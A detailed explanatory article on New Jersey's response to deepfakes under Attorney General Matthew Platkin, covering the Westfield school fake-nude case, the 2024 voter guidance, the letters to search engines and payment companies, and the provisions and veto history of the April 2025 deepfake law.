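# Matthew Platkin's actions against deceptive and sexually explicit deepfakes in New Jersey

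## The Westfield High School case and Francesca Mani's campaign

Matthew Platkin was attorney general of New Jersey from February 2022 until January 2026. In that time, software that fabricates convincing pictures, video and speech of real people became cheap and easy to use. His office responded by issuing guidance to voters, supporting a state law that Governor Phil Murphy signed in April 2025, and pressuring search engines and payment companies. Much of the law's public backing came from a 2023 case at a suburban high school, in which boys circulated fake nude pictures of their classmates and the police charged nobody.

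New Jersey's governor nominates the attorney general, and the state Senate confirms the nominee. Platkin was Murphy's chief counsel from 2018 to 2020, according to a biography by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). He became acting attorney general on February 14, 2022, and the Senate confirmed him that September. Jennifer Davenport held the post by June 2026, as Knapp reported in *Social media giant Meta loses bid to dismiss New Jersey lawsuit* (2026).

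The attorney general is New Jersey's chief law enforcement officer. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, the Criminal Justice Act of 1970 gives the attorney general broad supervisory authority over 21 county prosecutors' offices and 38,000 law enforcement officers. The office's Division of Criminal Justice also brings its own cases and trains prosecutors and police statewide. The act, as printed in Justia's *2015 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2015), provides for "general supervision" with a view to "effective and uniform enforcement of the criminal laws". Another section, in Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021), allows the attorney general in certain circumstances to supersede a county prosecutor or intervene in a single investigation. County prosecutors still keep day-to-day authority over criminal cases, under a provision in Justia's *2013 New Jersey Revised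 Statutes* (2013). The decision whether to charge a teenager in Westfield therefore lay first with the town's police and the Union County prosecutor. Platkin did not run the case, but it is part of his record because he supervised both.

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The Westfield pictures were also nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means nude or sexual pictures of a real person, genuine or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. If the person is under 18, such a picture may also count as child sexual abuse material, though in 2023 lawyers disagreed about when a fabricated one did. Some tools swap a victim's face onto a pornographic performer's body. A nudify app needs only an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, which it turns into a fake nude within seconds.

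### What happened at the school

According to a lawsuit complaint that Singer summarized in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (2024), a male student asked to connect with a 15-year-old classmate whose Instagram account was private in the summer of 2023, and she accepted. He then allegedly copied photographs of her and several other girls from their social media accounts, used an AI app to make nude images of them, and shared the images in a Snapchat group. The school has not confirmed these details, but its spokesperson, Mary Ann McGann, said that the event took place over the summer and came to the school's attention on October 20, as Hadero reported in *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections* (2023).

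Nobody has established how many girls the pictures showed. More than 30 learned on October 20 that they might be in them, according to NBC News' *For teen girls victimized by ‘deepfake’ nudes, there is little recourse* (2023). Dorota Mani, whose daughter Francesca was then 14, said under oath that there were "several victims", and the complaint refers to the plaintiff and "several other minor girls". The larger figure counts girls the school warned, so these accounts need not conflict. A firm count would have required someone in authority to look at the images, and by Dorota Mani's account neither the girls who raised the alarm nor any school employee had seen them.

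The principal, Mary Asfendis, wrote to parents the same day, calling the matter "a very serious incident" and saying the school believed that any images had been deleted and were no longer circulating. Dorota Mani objects to much of what the school did next. The fullest statement of the family's case is her testimony in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024). She testified that staff announced the girls' names over the intercom but removed all but one of the boys discreetly from class, refused Francesca's request for a counselor during a meeting with the vice principal, and offered no proof that anyone had deleted the pictures. She also said that a harassment and bullying report the family filed in November should have produced an outcome within 10 days but had produced none by March.

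The account of the punishment also comes from the family. Dorota Mani told Congress that one boy received a one-day suspension and the others received none. In Singer's account, Mani recalled administrators mentioning "one or two days". The district has neither confirmed nor denied this, citing student confidentiality. It says it immediately opened an investigation, notified and consulted the police, and gave the sophomore class group counseling. McGann told Forbes for its article *Teen Boys Deepfaked Her Daughter. Then The School Made It Worse* (2024) that the investigation followed the student code of conduct.

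### Why the police charged nobody

Westfield police had declined to bring charges by the end of January 2024. Three explanations are in circulation, and they point to different remedies.

Francesca Mani gave the best-known explanation for the school's weak discipline. *New Jersey governor signs bill criminalizing deepfakes*, in New Jersey Monitor, reported her saying, when Murphy signed the 2025 act, that school officials had told her they could do little more because "there are no AI laws". Her mother has also said that the school repeatedly used the absence of state and federal laws as an excuse. But a school does not need a criminal statute to discipline a pupil. In Beverly Hills, California, the school board approved the expulsion of five students about two weeks after administrators learned that five boys had made similar pictures. If the problem at Westfield was the school's reluctance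 to act, the obvious remedy was a better code of conduct, which is where the Manis began.

Jon Bramnick, a Republican state senator, told NBC News that law enforcement had expressed concern to him that the incident would amount only to a "cyber-type harassment claim" under existing law. Bramnick thought the law should treat it more severely because, in his view, anyone who puts a child's face on a naked body has made "child pornography". His account of law enforcement's concern is second-hand, and the police and the county prosecutor did not answer reporters' questions at the time. If it is accurate, the case for a new statute is strong. There is some support for that case from Florida, where police arrested two middle school students in December 2023 under a law that specifically covers any "altered sexual depiction" shared without consent.

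Several lawyers doubted that the gap was so wide, at least where the victims were children. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an advocacy group against this kind of abuse, told Hadero that New Jersey's existing law on the sexual exploitation of minors might already apply, but that adults had no such protection. In March 2024 the FBI warned that distributing realistic AI-made images of identifiable minors in sexually explicit conduct was already illegal. That wording leaves room for argument over images that show only nudity, and witnesses at the House hearing disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an internet industry group, said that most AI abuses called for enforcing existing law, but he conceded that there was a gap in the law here because, in his reading, prosecutors needed a real photograph of abuse. Ari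 Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, answered that enforcing current laws was not enough and that only a specific prohibition would deter people before the harm was done.

The remaining explanation concerns evidence. According to the complaint, police told the plaintiff's family on January 24, 2024, that they could not pursue charges "at that time" because they could not use the facts the school had gathered, and because the accused boy and other potential witnesses would not talk or hand over their devices. TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) supports this account. It reports that about three months before the suit, the police chief, Christopher Battiloro, and the mayor had said that interviews school administrators conducted without a parent or lawyer present were inadmissible. Battiloro also said that investigators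 always need the cooperation of those involved.

In Dorota Mani's slightly different version, officers sat in on the school's interviews without the boys' parents present. Forbes connects her account with a 2000 New Jersey Supreme Court ruling that generally bars statements made in police custody by children under 14 without a parent. But the accused boy was 15, according to WPG Talk Radio's *NJ teen victim of AI nudes sues student accused of spreading them*, so the rule as Forbes states it would not have covered him. Exactly why the interviews were useless is unclear.

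The account about evidence has the firmest support of these, because the police chief gave much of it in public before anyone had gone to court. It also helps the argument for a new law least, because prosecutors under any statute would still have had to show who made the pictures and who passed them on, and the proof was on phones that the police never examined. A graver or clearer offense might have given detectives more reason to pursue the case. In Issaquah, Washington, where a boy allegedly made similar images that autumn, police obtained several search warrants. Still, an attorney general can address botched interviews and unexamined phones through training and supervision, without waiting for the Legislature. No statement by Platkin's office about Westfield in 2023 or 2024 was found.

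### The suit against a classmate

With no prosecution in prospect, one of the girls sued anonymously, as Jane Doe, in a federal complaint dated February 2, 2024, as Moen reported in *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (2024). Her lawyers allege that a male classmate created, possessed and disclosed nonconsensual nude images of her and other girls, in violation of federal and state law, and that sharing them amounted to distributing child pornography. They did not sue any public body, though in the complaint they criticize the police at length for never finding out how far the pictures had spread.

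Reports differ on the sum at stake. WPG Talk Radio gives it as $150,000 for each fake image the boy created and shared, while Moen gives it as $150,000 for each time he shared the images, which could total far more. Within about two weeks, a judge issued a temporary restraining order that barred the boy from viewing or sharing any nude images of Doe, revealing her identity, or deleting data from his phone, computer or other devices. The ban on deleting data protected the kind of evidence that the police had failed to obtain.

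Early press reports described the boy's parents as defendants, but in late 2024 Doe was still asking the court's permission to add them, along with a second family. According to Law360's *AI Deepfake Teen Victim Seeks ‘Novel’ Parental Duty, Defendant Says* (2024), the boy's side objected that she wanted to impose a "novel" and "fundamentally unfair" duty on parents to answer for everything a child does with technology. The fairness objection has some force, since few parents in 2023 had heard of a nudify app. But a teenager is unlikely to have $150,000, so a judgment without the parents might be worth little.

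Doe's lawyer, Shane Vogt, has since explained why the case moved slowly. His client at first wanted mainly to learn what had happened and which pictures the boy had used. Because the claims rest partly on federal child pornography statutes, he said in Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, and information became extremely hard to get. The same obstacle had stopped the police. Vogt also rejected the idea that no law applied, saying he had found "viable claims under existing statutes, particularly federal laws". He represents one party, and no court is known to have tested that view in this case. In October 2025 he still spoke of the suit as one he was working on, and no settlement or ruling on its merits is known. By then he had also helped bring a separate suit against the company behind ClothOff, a nudify app.

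### From the school board to Washington

The Manis are not part of either suit. "The legal (lawsuit) route was never really my thing," Dorota Mani told TAPinto. She said she wanted the boys held accountable but would leave it to prosecutors and police to decide to what degree. Her daughter Francesca says her own mood changed on October 20. As she left the office where she had learned that she was a victim, she saw a group of boys in the hallway laughing at girls who were upset. Her mother said "she turned from sad to mad".

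The Manis started with the school's rules. Dorota Mani had lawyers from McCarter & English draft new policies, which she submitted to the Westfield Board of Education. In March 2024 she told Congress that the existing policies still referred to Walkmans, pagers and beepers and did not mention AI. At a board meeting later that month, she accused the district of a "master class of making this incident vanish into thin air". The superintendent, Raymond González, replied that all districts were grappling with the technology and that Westfield was educating students and setting clear guidelines.

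State Senator Kristin Corrado had introduced a deepfake bill earlier in 2023, before the Westfield case became public. She did so after reading about people who used deepfakes to get around laws against revenge porn. The bill had stalled for months, but Corrado told Hadero that it now had a good chance because of the attention on Westfield. Bramnick agreed to co-sponsor legislation after speaking with several of the girls and their parents. The Manis gave legislators a constituent with a name and a story, and a reason to act quickly on an idea that predated their campaign.

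The case quickly drew attention in Congress. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in November 2023, a speaker cited the pictures from "a New Jersey high school" as an example of the harm deepfakes do. The same month Tom Kean Jr., the Republican who represents Westfield in Congress, introduced a bill to require labels on AI-generated content. The Manis attended the State of the Union address in March 2024 as his guests, and Dorota testified the following week. Francesca testified in June. In *Testimony of Ms. Francesca Mani* (2024), she urged senators to pass Ted Cruz's bill on intimate images because teenagers would otherwise go on making such pictures, and because AI was "also a tool for predators".

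Her mother asked for much more than criminal penalties. In a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee that November, Dorota Mani (2024) called for AI lessons in schools, labels on synthetic content and reform of Section 230, the federal rule that online services are generally not liable for what their users post. She also urged Google, Microsoft and payment firms including Visa, PayPal and American Express to act without waiting for legislation. Platkin later pressed both the technology and payment industries.

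Francesca Mani and Platkin both spoke at an event in Newark in April 2025 marking the signing of the state's deepfake law. Platkin called deepfakes a "powerful tool for deception when used maliciously". Mani addressed her former principal by name: "Doing nothing is no longer an option, Ms. Asfendis." Later that year she went to the White House for the signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law that covers the publication of sexually explicit deepfakes. By 2026, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, she was working with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other lawmakers on the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of deepfakes sue the people who make them.

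## Platkin's position on deepfakes in elections and harassment

Platkin treats deepfakes as a new way to commit familiar wrongs. When Murphy signed the deepfake law in April 2025, Platkin said it targeted people who would misuse the technology "to defraud or hurt others", according to the State of New Jersey's *Governor Murphy Signs Bipartisan Legislation Establishing Civil and Criminal Penalties* (2025). That August he called sexual imagery shared without consent "devastating, no matter how it originated", as Edwards reported in *N.J. attorney general joins bipartisan push to curb deepfake abuse*. The same week, the attorneys general of New Jersey and 44 other states warned technology companies about chatbots that flirt with children, writing that bad conduct is not excusable "simply because it is done by a machine".

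The argument, at its strongest, is that a woman whose face appears in a fake sex video suffers much as she would if a former partner had leaked a real one. Likewise, a voter who stays home because of a fake phone call loses a vote just as one who believes a forged leaflet does. The state can therefore address these harms without banning the technology. It should warn the people likely to be fooled and punish those who misuse the tools. It should also press the companies that make misuse easy, because one search engine or card network can affect far more offenders than a prosecutor can. A policy based on harm leaves film effects and parody alone, and it does not have to change whenever the software does.

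The argument applies better to fraud and harassment than to politics. Fraud is a crime, but lying about a political opponent usually is not, so someone can mislead thousands of people with a political deepfake without breaking an older law. In 2024, Platkin's office responded to political deepfakes mainly by advising voters.

### The October 2024 voter guidance

Platkin and Lieutenant Governor Tahesha Way issued a two-page guide on October 2, 2024, about a month before the presidential election. Way took part as secretary of state, New Jersey's chief election official. Platkin said in the announcement that by raising awareness they were "minimizing this potential threat to our electoral process" (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, *As 2024 Presidential Election Approaches, Lt. Governor Way and Attorney General Platkin*, 2024). The state enacted its deepfake law six months later.

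The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's guide, *Voter Alert*, gives two examples of deepfakes. Earlier that year, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a fake voice of President Joe Biden encouraged them not to vote in the primary. In 2023, someone had mixed fake photographs of Donald Trump with real pictures and footage to damage his reputation. The guide links to a Reuters report on the second case, in which Ron DeSantis, Trump's rival for the Republican nomination, had used apparently fake pictures of Trump kissing Anthony Fauci, the former federal infectious disease official. Way and Platkin also warned that family and friends may unknowingly share deepfakes.

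Their advice takes the form of a checklist that spells WATCH:

- Wait before sharing, and do not share if you are unsure.
- Ask questions. Does the content make sense, or does it seem off?
- Trace the source. Who sent it, and where did it start?
- Check what election officials say, and see whether fact-checkers such as PolitiFact have looked into the claim.
- Help by telling the state about anything that looks like false election information.

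Only the second step relies much on the viewer's judgment of the content. Way and Platkin conceded that it is difficult to recognize a fake "just by looking or listening to it", and they did not tell voters to look for odd hands or mismatched lips. This was sensible, because advice about visual flaws goes out of date as the software improves and can make people trust a fake that lacks them. Ashley (2026) reported in *Voter vigilance key as AI election misinformation gets more realistic* that AI-made election content was becoming more realistic and more common by October 2026. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, revised her 2024 guide that month, as Katz (2026) reported in *AG James releases updated guide on AI election misinformation*.

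The guide's two examples show that checking sources helps with some election deepfakes more than others. A voter who hears that their polling place has moved, or that voting in the primary is pointless, can call the state's voter hotline or a county election office and get a reliable answer. Official sources are much less help with the pictures of Trump kissing someone, because election offices have no record of whether that happened. Tracing the pictures to their source would not have shown whether they were authentic either, because they came from a real rival campaign. That leaves fact-checkers, who need time, and a fake released the night before an election may influence voters before a fact-check is published.

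Way and Platkin went too far in suggesting that people share no election information unless it comes from an official source and someone has fact-checked it. A voter who followed this literally could not forward an accurate newspaper story about a candidate. Constant warnings about fakes may also help a politician who is caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as AI-generated.

Voters were to send reports to info@sos.nj.gov, though a second copy of the *Voter Alert*, on the Division of Elections website, lists nj.elections@sos.nj.gov. Both addresses belong to the secretary of state, so reports went first to Way's department and not to Platkin's prosecutors. Three weeks after the guide came out, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Lt. Governor Way, Attorney General Platkin, and OHSP Director Doran Announce Safeguards* (2024) promised "proper action" on any report that proved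 to concern false information, but did not explain what that action would be. The Office of Public Integrity and Accountability, part of Platkin's department, would monitor claims of election fraud and voter intimidation and refer reports of interference to local and federal law enforcement as needed. Both announcements came before election day and neither includes a count of reports, so it is unclear whether voters made much use of the addresses.

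### Harassment and the signing of the 2025 law

In his statement at the April 2025 signing, Platkin focused on harm to people, saying that AI can be used "maliciously or irresponsibly to damage lives and reputations". He thanked the Legislature and Murphy for the new protections. He did not mention elections, though Way called election interference an attack on "the very foundation of our democracy". The speakers may simply have divided the subject among themselves, but the difference matches Platkin's later record, which deals much more with sexual deepfakes than with political ones.

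He also described the law's safeguards and remedies as "carefully tailored", preempting a concern shared by the law's critics that it could punish legitimate speech. His use of "irresponsibly" is slightly at odds with that description, since a careless person may not intend to defraud or hurt anyone.

An earlier initiative by his Division on Civil Rights, announced in January 2025, also concerned AI and "bias-based harassment". The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025), does not mention deepfakes and deals mostly with automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and credit.

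Prosecutors can use a criminal law against misuse to charge a boy who makes fake nudes of his classmates, as at Westfield, if the police can prove what he did. Such a law does much less about the search engines that lead users to these apps or the card networks that process the payments. Platkin and attorneys general from other states turned to those companies in August 2025.

### The letters to search engines and payment companies

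Attorneys general from 44 states and three territories signed two letters dated August 22, 2025. Charity Clark of Vermont wrote them and Platkin was one of five co-sponsors, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Treg Taylor Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). The other four came from Kentucky, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Utah, so the core group included both Republicans and Democrats. Platkin said deepfakes create "new avenues for abuse that must be halted".

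Both letters open with the same account of the harm. The signers mention celebrities such as Taylor Swift and "every-day teenagers in New Jersey", with a link to a news story about Westfield. They also cite findings that 98% of fake videos online are nonconsensual intimate imagery and that the ten leading sites for it have drawn more than 300 million video views. Those figures come from a 2023 publication by Security Hero and were about two years old when the attorneys general used them. The figures cover videos, while the Westfield case and many others in schools involved still pictures. They support the claim that most deepfake video is sexual, but they are a poor guide to how often teenagers make sexual deepfakes of one another.

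In the first letter, the State Attorneys General (2025) asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to describe how they currently demote, restrict or block such imagery and the tools for making it, and to commit to doing more. They argued mainly by comparing these searches with searches on other dangerous topics. Searches for how to build a bomb generally return government resources, encyclopedia articles and responsible scientific writing, and searches for how to commit suicide return crisis phone numbers and links to treatment. But searches for "undress apps" or "deepfake porn" quickly produced direct links to the imagery and ranked lists of the best apps, with no warning beyond an occasional blurred thumbnail. The attorneys general wanted these searches to show warnings and steer people away from harmful content.

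The comparison shows that search companies can do this when they choose to, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if they did. A crisis line helps the person searching, who is the one in danger, whereas someone looking for a nudify app is usually a danger to somebody else and may click past a warning. Removing the apps from the results, as search engines mostly do with bomb recipes, would be a stronger remedy. It would at least make them harder for a curious 15-year-old to find, though sellers can rename an app faster than a company can update a list of blocked terms.

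The second letter went to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. The State Attorneys General (2025) asked how each company identifies sellers of deepfake tools and content and stops them from taking payments, and again asked for a commitment to do more. They pointed out that some sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their webpages. They wanted the companies to search for and remove such sellers without waiting for a complaint.

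This is the more persuasive of the two requests. The payment companies already had terms of service against harmful uses, so the attorneys general were asking them to enforce their own rules, and cutting off a seller raises fewer free-speech problems than changing what people can find. There was also a precedent in 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub over videos of sexual assault, as Goldstein-Street recalled in *WaState moves to stop spread of deepfake porn online*. But in Goldstein-Street's other example, the generative AI company Civitai lost its payment processor over concerns about nonconsensual imagery and turned to cryptocurrency. Losing card payments probably drives away many of a seller's casual customers, but it does not necessarily close the business.

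The companies said little publicly. A Mastercard spokesperson told Payments Dive that the company had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific instances when it saw them or learned of them. That falls short of the active search the attorneys general had asked for, and a policy against "unlawful" activity could miss apps that are legal to sell even where the pictures they make are illegal to share. The other five payment companies did not immediately respond. Microsoft declined to comment to Goldstein-Street, who noted that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo already let people ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves from search results. Those tools help victims after the pictures exist, but the attorneys general wanted to make the pictures harder to produce.

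Neither letter sets a deadline, accuses a company of breaking a law or threatens a lawsuit. The signers began by professing "the utmost respect for the First Amendment" and presented their demands as requests. Florida was one of six states that did not sign, and a spokesperson for its attorney general, James Uthmeier, told Payments Dive that "more needs to be done".

Advocacy groups later made the same complaint more sharply. On May 19, 2026, UltraViolet (2026) and its partners, 54 organizations in all, wrote to the attorneys general that the companies had not heeded the August requests or a later letter from 35 attorneys general to Elon Musk's xAI. They wrote that there was "no more space for letters and meetings" and called for legal action against Apple and Google. Most of their evidence concerns app stores, which the August letters had not addressed. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency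 Project, a watchdog group, had identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Apple then removed 27 and Google 31, though Google later reinstated many of them. This is good evidence that large companies act when they are given a list but do not look very hard without one. It does not show whether web search results or card payments had changed since August.

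### Keeping state deepfake laws in force

The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but House Republicans were reportedly considering a similar measure for a defense bill that autumn, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). On November 25, Platkin and 35 other attorneys general urged congressional leaders to reject the measure. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* summarizes their letter, listing state laws against AI-generated explicit material and deepfakes first, followed by laws against deceiving voters and consumers.

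Platkin's statement in WRNJ Radio's *Platkin joins bipartisan attorneys general urging Congress* was about AI-enabled crime and chatbots in general. He called it "outrageous" that Congress would stop states from protecting their residents. Members of the House made the connection to sexual abuse more directly, warning in a letter from the Office of Representative Ross (2025) that a broad moratorium would "wipe out" state and local efforts to protect women and girls from AI-facilitated harassment.

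Congress had not settled the wording of such a ban, so it is unclear how much of New Jersey's law it would have blocked. The law covers deceptive media whether or not anyone used AI to make it, so the state could have argued that the law was not an AI regulation. Defendants would still have gained a new argument for dismissal, and prosecutors might have hesitated to bring cases under such a recent law.

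Whether Congress would override state AI laws was still undecided after Platkin left office. A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Because it covered only development, the bill seemed to leave room for state laws against misusing finished AI tools, the kind Platkin had supported. Days later, Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported a proposed bargain in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass several federal ones in return, including the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. For people shown in fake pictures, the value of that trade would depend on whether federal law protected them at least as well as the state law it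 replaced.

### Statements since January 2026

RegulatingAI's *State vs Big Tech* (2026), a publicity release, summarizes a podcast interview that is the nearest thing to a later statement by Platkin on deepfakes. The release is dated May 26, 2026, but still calls him attorney general, so he may have recorded the interview before he left office. It also credits him with "leadership" of the 36 attorneys general who opposed the federal ban, but the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) names New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah as the lead states and New Jersey only as a signatory.

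According to the summary, Platkin warned that convincing fakes endanger democratic processes and older people, whom scammers often target. He acknowledged that the First Amendment and Section 230, which shields online services from liability, limit what a state can do in some cases. That may help explain the polite tone of the August letters. He proposed heavily reforming or repealing Section 230 because he believed that companies without liability have too little reason to put safety ahead of profit.

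He also argued that existing consumer protection law, which states had used against tobacco and opioid companies, could apply to AI without entirely new categories of law. This can be reconciled with his support for a new deepfake statute if the older law is for companies that misrepresent the safety of their products, and the new one is for individuals who use those products to hurt someone. But a search engine that only lists a nudify app has not obviously misrepresented anything, so consumer protection law may not apply to some of the companies Platkin had written to.

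In private practice, Platkin has brought AI-related cases that are not about deepfakes. His new firm sued OpenAI over mental health harms it attributes to ChatGPT (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). In July 2026, he filed a defamation suit against the businessman Kevin O'Leary and Fox News over remarks about opponents of an AI project in Utah (New Jersey Globe, 2026).

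## What the April 2025 law punishes, and the free-speech dispute over it

The law that Murphy signed on April 2, 2025, makes it a crime to create or share a deepfake only if the purpose is to commit another offense. It therefore excludes most satire and political argument, but also some deepfakes that do real damage.

### What counts as deceptive media

The law regulates "deceptive audio or visual media". Under the definition in the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40*, the official text of the act, a work must meet four conditions:

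- It is a video, film, sound recording, electronic image or photograph, something substantially derived from one of these, or a forged document or piece of writing.
- It appears to a reasonable person to depict someone's speech, conduct or writing realistically.
- That person did not in fact say, do or write what it depicts.
- Its production depended substantially on technical means, and not on another person's ability to do an impersonation.

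The law does not require a deepfake to be made with AI. It covers a forged letter or a photograph altered by hand on a computer, but not an impressionist's prank call.

The definition probably covers a fake nude, though less clearly than a fake speech. A defense lawyer could argue that a still picture of a naked body depicts no "conduct", but posing naked for a camera is conduct, and the Legislature's findings at the start of the act mention depictions of sexual abuse and exploitation of children and non-consenting adults.

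### The offenses and the penalties

New Jersey grades crimes from the first degree, the most serious, to the fourth. The act makes it a third-degree crime to create, solicit, disclose or use deceptive media with the aim of attempting or furthering "any crime or offense", or knowing that someone else will use it that way. Soliciting includes asking for a fake and advertising the ability to make one. The person must also have acted "without license or privilege", a phrase the act does not define.

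The act's non-exhaustive list of underlying offenses includes harassment, cyber-harassment, hazing, false public alarms and endangering the welfare of children. It also includes whole chapters of the criminal code, which committee statements in the NJ State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist* identify as sexual offenses, bias crimes, theft, forgery and fraud, perjury, and obstruction of justice. The underlying offense does not have to succeed, because the creator's crime is complete once they have made the fake for that purpose.

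Anyone who "knowingly or recklessly" discloses a work created in violation of the act commits a lesser, fourth-degree crime, even if they have no criminal purpose of their own. This offense is meant for people who share a fake that somebody else made to hurt or defraud its subject.

News reports often blurred these distinctions. WHYY's *Creating and sharing deceptive AI-generated media is now a crime* described creating and sharing deceptive deepfakes as punishable by up to five years in prison. Five years is the maximum for a third-degree crime, which requires the criminal purpose or knowledge. Third-degree crimes ordinarily carry three to five years, but the Legislature's analysts noted that a presumption against prison generally applies to first-time offenders. A fourth-degree crime carries up to 18 months, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A3585*, a summary of a later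 bill. Sharing a deepfake that has no connection to any offense is not a crime under the act.

The maximum fine for both the third-degree and fourth-degree offenses is $30,000, double the usual $15,000 for a third-degree crime. Merging convictions normally spares a defendant separate punishment for overlapping crimes, but the act prohibits it. For example, an adult who clones a man's voice and uses it to trick the man's grandmother out of money could be convicted separately of the theft, of making the recording and of using it. The judge would have to make the sentence for each deepfake crime consecutive to the sentence for the theft.

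The Legislature justified the law in its findings by saying that deepfakes amplify the harm of the underlying crime. That is plausible for a fake nude that spreads through a school, but less obvious for phone fraud, where the victim loses the same money whether the caller used software or was a good mimic. In *Reducing harm from deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, told an Assembly committee that reported losses to scammers posing as friends or family had fallen from $76 million in 2022 to $68 million in 2023, the year voice cloning made headlines. The figures do not show that the technology is harmless, because nobody knew how many of those scams involved cloned voices, but they do show how little evidence legislators had about its effect on fraud.

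Victims can also sue in the state's Superior Court without waiting for a conviction. A court may award actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 for each knowing or reckless violation, and lawyers' fees. It may also issue orders such as an injunction. Punitive damages require proof of willful disregard of the law. A victim is anyone the violation injures, psychologically or financially, so if a caller defrauds a grandmother by copying a man's voice, both she and the man could sue. The $1,000 minimum is unlikely to deter many people. Lawyers' fees may matter more, because they give a lawyer a reason to take a case against a defendant who caused great distress but little measurable loss.

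### Who is exempt

The act does not apply to content that a reasonable viewer or listener would understand as criticism, comment, satire, parody, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research. It also exempts anything a reasonable person would not believe to be authentic. News organizations may publish a deepfake solely to report newsworthy facts, but must label it if they know it is deceptive. Broadcasters, websites and other media are exempt when they merely sell space or time for an advertisement that contains a deepfake.

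The exemption for unbelievable content may unintentionally protect some sexual deepfakes. The March 2024 version of the bill gave people who shared a deepfake a defense if they clearly identified it as fake, but not if it showed nudity or sexual acts. The final act does not exclude such images from its exemption. A boy who captions a fake nude of a girl "AI, obviously" could argue that no reasonable viewer would believe it, although she may be just as humiliated. A court might answer that the caption does not change what the picture realistically depicts.

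Online services, cloud companies and commercial AI developers are exempt if they do not count as the "publisher, speaker, or information content provider" of the material, a condition that comes from Section 230. A website that hosts what its users upload will usually meet this condition. It is less clear whether a nudify app would, because its own software produces the image. But even a company that failed the condition would fall outside the law's crimes and civil suit, which apply only to a "natural person", meaning a human being. The condition therefore matters mainly for individuals who build or run such tools.

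The May 2024 version of the bill required AI developers that let users publish material to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep it lawful in order to qualify for an exemption, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed that requirement in June. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued against regulating developers because capable models were already widely available, people could run them on their own laptops, and the same voice software can be used to extort a victim or narrate a book for a blind reader. The last point is a good reason not to restrict general-purpose models, but it is a weak defense of nudify apps, which have few legitimate uses. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggested websites specializing in nonconsensual imagery as another place to intervene. In August 2025, Platkin tried to reach businesses that the act had left alone by sending letters to search engines and payment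 companies.

### Murphy's conditional veto

The Assembly first passed the bill 60 to 14 on June 28, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on January 30, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025). Murphy issued a conditional veto on March 17, which sent the bill back to the Legislature with the changes he required before signing it.

In his message on the bill, *Assembly Committee Substitute for Assembly Bill No. 3540* (New Jersey Governor's Office, 2025), the governor praised its aims and agreed that existing penalties might not be enough. But he wanted language precise enough to fight fraud and exploitation "without running afoul of constitutional precept", and noted that similar laws in other states already faced First Amendment challenges. He also asked for a statement of findings to explain the law's purpose.

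*P.L. 2025, Chapter 40* (2025), a marked-up text from the New Jersey Legislature, shows that the earlier bill made it a third-degree crime to share a deepfake that a person "knows or reasonably should know" someone had created unlawfully. Under that standard, someone who carelessly forwarded a deepfake without realizing what it was could have faced prison. Murphy reduced the offense to the fourth degree and required the person to act knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness.

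Murphy deleted the whole phrase about what the person knew, so someone could read "knowingly or recklessly" in the new wording as applying only to the act of sharing, and not to the fake's unlawful origin. This reading would make convictions easier than before, because almost everyone who forwards a picture does so knowingly. A court should reject that reading, since it would defeat the purpose of the veto.

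Murphy also removed a sentence that would have let a jury infer from a breach of an AI tool's terms of service that someone lacked "license or privilege." This clearly improved the bill. Companies write those terms to protect themselves and can change them at will, so criminal guilt could have depended partly on a private contract.

Another of his edits protected people who show a deepfake to a school administrator, lawyer, relative or other advocate in order to report it. Without it, a girl who showed the vice principal a fake nude of a friend might have worried that she was breaking the law.

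The bill Murphy received exempted content only if it was satire or criticism and a reasonable viewer would not take it as authentic. In the edit that did most for free speech, he changed a few words so that meeting either condition is enough. A realistic fake can therefore be lawful if it is recognizably part of a piece of commentary. Murphy also broadened the bill by adding liability for people who make or share a fake knowing that somebody else will use it to commit an offense.

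Kristin Corrado, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, said it was crucial "to err on the side of caution" with protected speech, according to a news article that Government Technology republished. Both houses approved the revised bill on March 24. New Jersey Monitor reported that the Senate was unanimous again and the Assembly voted 64 to 13, so most of the bill's opponents still opposed it after the veto. No public explanation is known from the 13 members who voted no.

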